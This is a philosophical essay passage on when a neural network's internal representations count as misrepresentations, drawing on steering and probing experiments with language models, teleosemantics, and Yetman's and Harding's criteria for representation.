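In two experiments from 2026, researchers edited the internal states of larger language models on questions the models get wrong. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 sets of questions in arithmetic, logic and other subjects. They asked each question twice, once for the answer alone and once for step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought). They then copied vectors from the written reasoning, one at a time, into the last position of the answer-only prompt. Some led the model to the correct answer, but most did not. For each question, they averaged the vectors that worked, subtracted half the average of those that failed, and rotated the original vector at that position to point in the resulting direction.

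Accuracy without written reasoning rose from 46% to 85% for Llama and from 52% to 86% for Qwen. Both models did better than they had with full reasoning (69% and 77%). The edit also corrected the answers to 64% of the questions Llama had got wrong under both prompts, and 70% of those Qwen had. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) had already found that reasoning that ends in a wrong answer often contains vectors that lead to the right one.

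These gains are much larger than those in the agreement experiment, but they are weaker evidence of misrepresentation. Mehrafarin and Konstas built each direction from vectors selected for producing the correct answer to that same question. On a true-or-false question, such a direction might just push the model toward "true". This can't be the whole explanation for arithmetic, where the edited model wrote out short calculations before answering. Still, the edit doesn't correct the representation of any particular property of the question, so it doesn't identify anything that the model had represented wrongly. The directions also had little in common. Averaging them over a set of questions left accuracy at 46% for Llama and 50% for Qwen. The experiment shows that the downstream system can produce the right answer from a suitable vector, but not what was wrong with the original one.

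Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, chose to probe for whether a piece of reasoning ends in a wrong answer. On 200 mathematics problems, a linear probe on a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 had an AUROC of 0.95, meaning that it gave a randomly chosen piece of wrong reasoning a higher error score than a randomly chosen piece of correct reasoning 95% of the time. When asked for its confidence, the model rated its wrong reasoning almost as high (4.55 out of 5) as its correct reasoning (4.87). Yuan and colleagues then subtracted the probe's "error" direction from the model's vectors as it wrote. Accuracy rose by at most 4 points, and the strongest version of the edit lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 6 points. Swapping in vectors from correct reasoning did more harm, with an even blend of the old and new vectors reducing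 that model's accuracy from 65% to zero.

They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", or in Harding's terms, that it meets Information but not Use. That is mostly right, but one of their results doesn't fit. In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model, subtracting the error direction raised accuracy from 33% to 47%. All the accuracies reported for that model in this test are multiples of one fifteenth, so the test may have had only 15 problems, in which case the gain was two problems.

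The experiment could not have shown misrepresentation in any case. If the vector represents the reasoning as wrong, and the reasoning is wrong, the vector is correct. Subtracting the error direction makes the vector less accurate, so there is no reason to expect better answers. A correcting edit would have to change the model's representation of whatever it got wrong in the problem itself, such as a quantity or the relation between two quantities. The swapped vectors might have done this, but they came from different text and differed in many other ways, so they fail the control condition badly.

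### Probes for truth

Researchers also train probes to read from a model's vectors whether a statement is true. For the state that such a probe reads to count as a belief, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the readings are mostly true on questions where the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: the readings fit together logically, so that a statement and its negation don't both come out true, and rewording a statement makes no difference.
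- Uniformity: the same method of decoding works across subjects, such as geography and arithmetic.
- Use: the model relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, to determine its output.

Probe accuracy alone is too easy a criterion to meet. An early truth probe by Azaria and Mitchell scored over 80% on common facts. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested it on negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. These errors are the probe's, and they give no reason to think the model has false beliefs about Paris.

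A requirement of accuracy leaves room for false beliefs because it applies to a set of questions and not to each answer. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the problem to interpreting someone who speaks an unknown language. An interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. Once this assumption has connected the speaker's words to the world, the interpreter can discover that the speaker is wrong about monetary policy. Similarly, a probe might read a model's state correctly on hundreds of settled facts and then read "true" for a false statement about something more obscure. Its record on the settled facts is a reason to think that the model has a false belief. Harding's criteria have the same structure, since Information concerns the vectors for a whole task, while a misrepresentation is a single vector.

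Herrmann and Levinstein are stricter here than Millikan, who holds that a beaver's splash can mean danger even if most splashes are false alarms. They want true beliefs to help explain why a model performs well, and they see little point in calling a state a belief if it is mostly wrong and its errors make no difference to performance.

Many other properties coincide with truth on settled facts, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. If a probe outputs "true" for a popular misconception, the model may believe the misconception, or its state may correctly record that the claim is popular. Determining which is the case requires editing the state. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If the state really is a belief, pushing "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward "false" should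 make the model recommend the newspaper. But the effect of an edit is harder to predict here than with singular and plural, because true beliefs are as useful for deceiving someone as for informing them. A researcher therefore has to know what the model is doing with its beliefs before deciding which change in its output would count as an improvement.

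## What makes an activation wrong, and whether the criterion is needed

An edit to a vector counts as a correction only if the unedited vector failed to meet some standard. Harding has the researcher set the standard by stipulating a task, while Millikan takes it from the history of selection or learning. The choice between these approaches rarely matters when researchers study a network on the task engineers trained it for, but it matters much more when nobody trained the network or when successive stages of training rewarded different things.

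### Two networks with the same weights

Suppose engineers train BERT to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and a random number generator happens to fill a second network with exactly the same weights. With 100 million weights of 16 bits each, the chance of this is one in 2^1,600,000,000, but the case is useful because the two networks differ only in their histories.

Both networks compute the same vector for "waltzes" and reject the same sentence about John. A probe that works on one works on the other, and every edit has the same effect on both. Harding's test uses only these facts and the task, so if the trained network misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb by that test, the accidental one does too. On Millikan's account, however, the accidental network represents nothing, because like the accidental double of a person, it has no history to give its parts functions. A downloaded copy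 of the trained network does have functions, because it was copied from something that did the job.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise the same problem for AI using Swampman, Donald Davidson's version of the accidental double, created by lightning in a swamp. They recommend Shea's answer, that Swampman has no settled representations at first but acquires them as learning from feedback stabilises some of his habits. By this standard, the accidental BERT could start to represent parts of speech if someone trained it further. It might do so even without training, since Shea also counts contributing to a system's own persistence as a stabilising process, and people might keep the network because it judges sentences well.

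Harding's verdict, that both networks misrepresent "waltzes" as a verb, is more useful to an engineer. It explains the two networks' answers equally well, and it predicts in both cases that correcting the vector will correct the answer.

If researchers stipulate the task, however, their choice affects which activations count as misrepresentations. Suppose a researcher scores BERT by how many grammatical sentences it rejects. Moving the vector for "waltzes" toward "noun" would then lower the score, so the vector would not count as a misrepresentation, even though it still leads BERT to treat a noun as a verb. Nothing in the network rules out this way of scoring. Harding accepts this relativity to stay out of the debate over whether a model's states mean anything independently of human interpreters. She argues that researchers need her tests however that debate ends, because even if models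 do represent the world, someone has to find out which features they represent.

### What training optimised a vector to do

Wentworth and Petersen think that researchers who study the insides of networks cannot ignore a network's training history. Researchers usually label a vector by finding out what it correlates with. Suppose a network has a "horse" vector that sometimes activates for a cow at night. A researcher who sees it respond to horses and some cows will probably decide that it has several meanings, when in fact the network is sometimes wrong. Wentworth concludes that the researcher has to ask what training optimised the vector to do, not just what it does. He isn't committed to teleosemantics, but he thinks it at least addresses a problem that correlational methods don't.

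Training records could in principle settle such a case. Suppose that during training the vector activated for 950 pictures of horses and 50 of cows at night. If these activations improved the network's output for the horses and worsened it for the cows, then the horses explain why training preserved the vector, and the activations for cows were mistakes. If they improved the output for both, the mixed reading is more plausible. The records are less informative if the training data contained no cows at night, because training then could not select against the confusion. Millikan would presumably still say that the vector means "horse", since cows explain none of its past success.

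It is also unclear how much pressure training puts on a single vector. Training scores the network's output, and a network could recognise horses perfectly even if each of its parts responded to an odd mixture of things, as long as the mixtures combined in the right way. Gradient descent adjusts every weight according to its effect on the score, but this shows only that a vector has the function of improving the score, not that it does so by signalling horses.

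One commenter on the dialogue replied that purposes are unnecessary, because bad predictions are enough to explain error. On this view, activating "horse" for a cow at night is a mistake if and only if it makes the observer predict badly, for instance about what a flashlight would show. An observer who confidently expects a horse and then sees a cow was wrong. But if the observer considers a brown coat and black and white patches equally likely, the state means "horse or cow at night", and there is no error. The commenter also wanted an account that covers mistakes with no bearing on survival, such as taking a comet for a star.

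This is a good way to find out what a vector means, and it resembles Harding's method of looking at what the rest of the network does with the vector. If a network for cleaning up images draws a mane whenever the vector is active, that is evidence that the vector means "horse", and it doesn't depend on any training records. But the reply explains one kind of error by another, because a prediction can itself be false. Something has to make the network's output a prediction about the animal and not just a grid of coloured dots. The obvious answer is that training compared such outputs with clean photographs, but that answer appeals to purposes again. So the commenter is probably right that researchers needn't trace the history of every vector, but they still need a standard for when the output is wrong.

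### Errors about text and errors about the world

Language models usually go through more than one kind of training, and each kind sets its own standard for what counts as an error. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text. Petersen points out that a model may be predicting its text well when it writes that the earth is flat. In that case, the model is wrong by its readers' standards but not by the standard of pretraining.

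Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, applies a consumer-based theory like Millikan's to a much simpler system, the 2013 algorithm Word2Vec. It has no attention heads or fine-tuning, according to Umeå University's talk announcement of the same title. Word2Vec gives each word a fixed vector, or embedding, and adjusts the embeddings until they are good at predicting which words occur near each other. Mallory argues that an embedding's descriptive content is a fact about the contexts in which the word appears. If so, the embedding for "Paris" can misrepresent how people use the word but not the city itself.

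Mallory also classes embeddings as what Millikan calls pushmi-pullyu representations, which both describe a situation and direct a response, as a beaver's splash does. Like the splashes, embeddings form a system, because transforming an embedding transforms its content in a corresponding way. But the analysis may not extend to the activation vectors that Harding tests. Word2Vec's embeddings are stored weights, and in *Representation in LLMs* Mallory distinguishes the contents stored in a network's weights from those of the activation vectors that pass through it.

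In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) describes an imaginary case in which whether a model is wrong depends on its task. Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly, and a model that has not been retrained still completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". That answer is wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict the next word, because most people still write "Warsaw".

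Williams would decide between these tasks by asking what stabilised the model's behaviour. In pretraining, this was the probability the model assigned to the next token, and a common falsehood would have served as well as a truth. In fine-tuning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the model learns to produce answers that this network scores highly. Since people prefer true answers, at least when they can recognise them, truth helps explain why the model answers as it does. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue similarly in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that predicting the next token is the model's proximate function, and that fine-tuning can add an ultimate function of producing true statements. A fine-tuned model that says something false fails to perform this function, so it misrepresents the world.

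The choice of standard can reverse the result of Harding's test. Suppose a pretrained model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney", and this is the most common completion in the relevant kind of text. A researcher edits a vector so that the probes read "Canberra", and the output changes to match. The edit improves the output if the task is to answer questions correctly, so by Harding's test the original vector misrepresented the capital. But if the task is to predict text, the edit makes the output worse, and the original vector doesn't count as a misrepresentation.

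Even so, a model whose task concerns only text could have inner states about the world. Williams imagines a model that works out the true capital, then shifts its answer away from the truth because the text seems to be by someone bad at geography. To test whether a model does anything like this, Williams proposes adjusting its vectors to better fit either the real relations between countries and capitals or the statistics of the words, and comparing how much each change improves the output.

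Williams discusses a partial test by Chen and colleagues, who pushed two pretrained models' vectors for cities toward or away from the cities' true coordinates and asked the models which country each city was in. Pushing the vectors away from the true coordinates made the answers much worse, while pushing them closer helped only slightly. Williams objects that Chen and colleagues scored the answers for truth, though pretraining had selected for probable text, and that they didn't test whether word statistics could explain the results instead. The first objection seems less serious than the second, because the true country is usually also the most probable word.

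In a later summary of their argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière still rely mainly on fine-tuning. They suggest, more tentatively, that text prediction alone may be enough in formal domains such as board games, where learning to predict moves can select for states that track the board, as in Othello-GPT.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argued in 2023 that learning within a prompt can give a model's states functions. If a prompt pairs several colour names with their numerical codes, the examples set a standard for the next answer that depends on the colours themselves. The model's weights don't change, but they cite evidence that the process is equivalent to a temporary round of training. Harding is unsure whether it stabilises anything in the required sense. There is another route in Millikan's theory, where a state can inherit a function from the mechanism that produces it, as with the rat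 that learns to avoid soap. If pretraining shaped a general mechanism for picking up tasks from examples, the states it produces for a new prompt could have functions that training never selected for directly.

In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, Cojocariu (2026) rejects this whole approach. Cojocariu argues that teleosemantics gained its credibility from work on animals that evolution selected for feeding and fleeing, and that it explains little about systems selected for using language well. Any connection between these systems' selection and the world comes from human raters.

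Relying on human judges doesn't seem fatal in itself. Farmers bred sheepdogs from dogs they approved of, but they approved of those dogs for moving sheep, so that is plausibly what the herding instincts are for. The same reasoning applies to language models when raters can check the facts. If the raters share a misconception, or can't tell a true answer from a plausible one, they reward answers only for being plausible, and a false answer that sounds right has done what training selected it to do. So whether a fine-tuned model's falsehoods are errors by its own standard may vary from subject to subject. The objection has less force against the robot-control models that Coelho Mollo and Millière mention in their summary. Training preserves some of those models' states because they help choose actions that succeed in the physical world.

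### Yetman's case against the criterion

All these proposals assume that a representation must be capable of error. Yetman leaves this out, and says that a system's inner state represents a feature z if it meets four conditions:

- Information: the state carries information about z.
- Exploitability: the system can use that information.
- Behaviour: using the information enables robust behaviour related to z, meaning behaviour that small changes in the circumstances would not disrupt.
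- Role: the state plays a part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Yetman presents the conditions as jointly sufficient and takes no position on whether they are necessary. They exclude many things that carry information. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about which inks the printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent the inks, because its owner does nothing that relates to them.

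Yetman's argument against Harding's Misrepresentation criterion has five steps:

1. The reason for including the criterion is that correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure.
2. A driver who uses an accurate map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost.
3. A driver who stays on the highways will do perfectly well with a map that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else.
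4. So the accuracy of a representation does not by itself explain success or failure.
5. So a list of criteria for representation need not include the possibility of misrepresentation.

The highway map example is weaker than it looks, because the driver relies only on what the map shows about highways, and all of that is correct. That accuracy explains the driver's success, and the map's errors elsewhere would explain a failure if the driver left the highway. Yetman expects Harding to answer by restricting the claim to the task of driving on highways, and objects to making representation relative to tasks. But this answer only requires that a map can be right about some things and wrong about others.

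The upside-down map shows that an accurate representation can produce failure. The map's accuracy still helps explain the failure, because someone who reads it upside down goes wrong in a predictable direction, while someone who follows a random scribble could end up anywhere. A representation's content and the system's use of it together explain the behaviour, and a state can have correctness conditions even if it explains nothing apart from that use. Harding's criterion requires no more than this, since she treats misrepresentation as one source of failure among others.

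The analogy with maps is also imperfect, because a map's maker decides which way up it goes, but nobody labels the vectors in a network. If a probe read "singular" from a vector and the later layers always treated it as "plural", we would naturally conclude that the probe's labels were reversed. The later layers can be misreading the vector only if something other than their present behaviour determines what the vector represents, and a history of successful use is one candidate.

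Yetman adds in a footnote that knowledge is a representational state that cannot be false, so requiring that representations can be wrong would mistakenly exclude it. But most beliefs that count as knowledge could have been false, and they would then still have been the same kind of state, though not knowledge.

A more serious problem for Yetman is that without conditions of correctness the disjunction problem returns. Suppose that horses and night-time cows both cause a state that makes an animal approach whatever it sees. The state carries information about horses, and the animal uses it in robust behaviour toward them. The same is true of the category "horse or cow at night", so Yetman's conditions allow both contents. If the content is "horse or cow at night", the animal never makes a mistake. Calling the behaviour "related to horses" would exclude the cows only if approaching a cow counted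 as a failure, and Yetman deliberately ties representation to robust behaviour instead of success. The test for Exploitability has a similar gap, because it measures whether altering the state changes behaviour in ways appropriate to its supposed content, which presupposes that the content is already settled.

Yetman's conditions are for representing a particular feature z, so they have to determine both which states are representations and what each one means. Yetman therefore can't defend them by replying that they are only meant to determine the first, even though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the two questions and a theory might treat them separately.

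Most of the premises hold, then. Accurate representations can lead to failure, mostly inaccurate ones can lead to success, and accuracy alone explains neither. Yetman is also right that we therefore can't simply equate misrepresentation with failure. But it doesn't follow that a state could represent something without being able to misrepresent it.

Yetman's complaint about tasks is separate from this argument, and stronger. A map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets between any two points in the city, and Yetman argues that a claim about what a system represents should likewise help explain its behaviour across many tasks. On Harding's definition, a result about grammaticality judgements doesn't show what BERT represents when it fills in missing words. Yetman concedes that this is not a serious fault given Harding's practical aims. Landau and Keren doubt that researchers can assess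 content independently of any task, since a state's function helps determine its content.

Researchers could recover much of the generality by running the test on several tasks. If the same vectors passed for judging grammaticality, subject–verb agreement and predicting missing words, researchers could reasonably say that BERT represents parts of speech, without mentioning a task. But more tests would not help when a vector is right for one task and wrong for another, as the vector for "Sydney" is. A researcher needs a reason to prefer one of the tasks before calling that vector right or wrong without qualification, and the model's training history can provide that reason.
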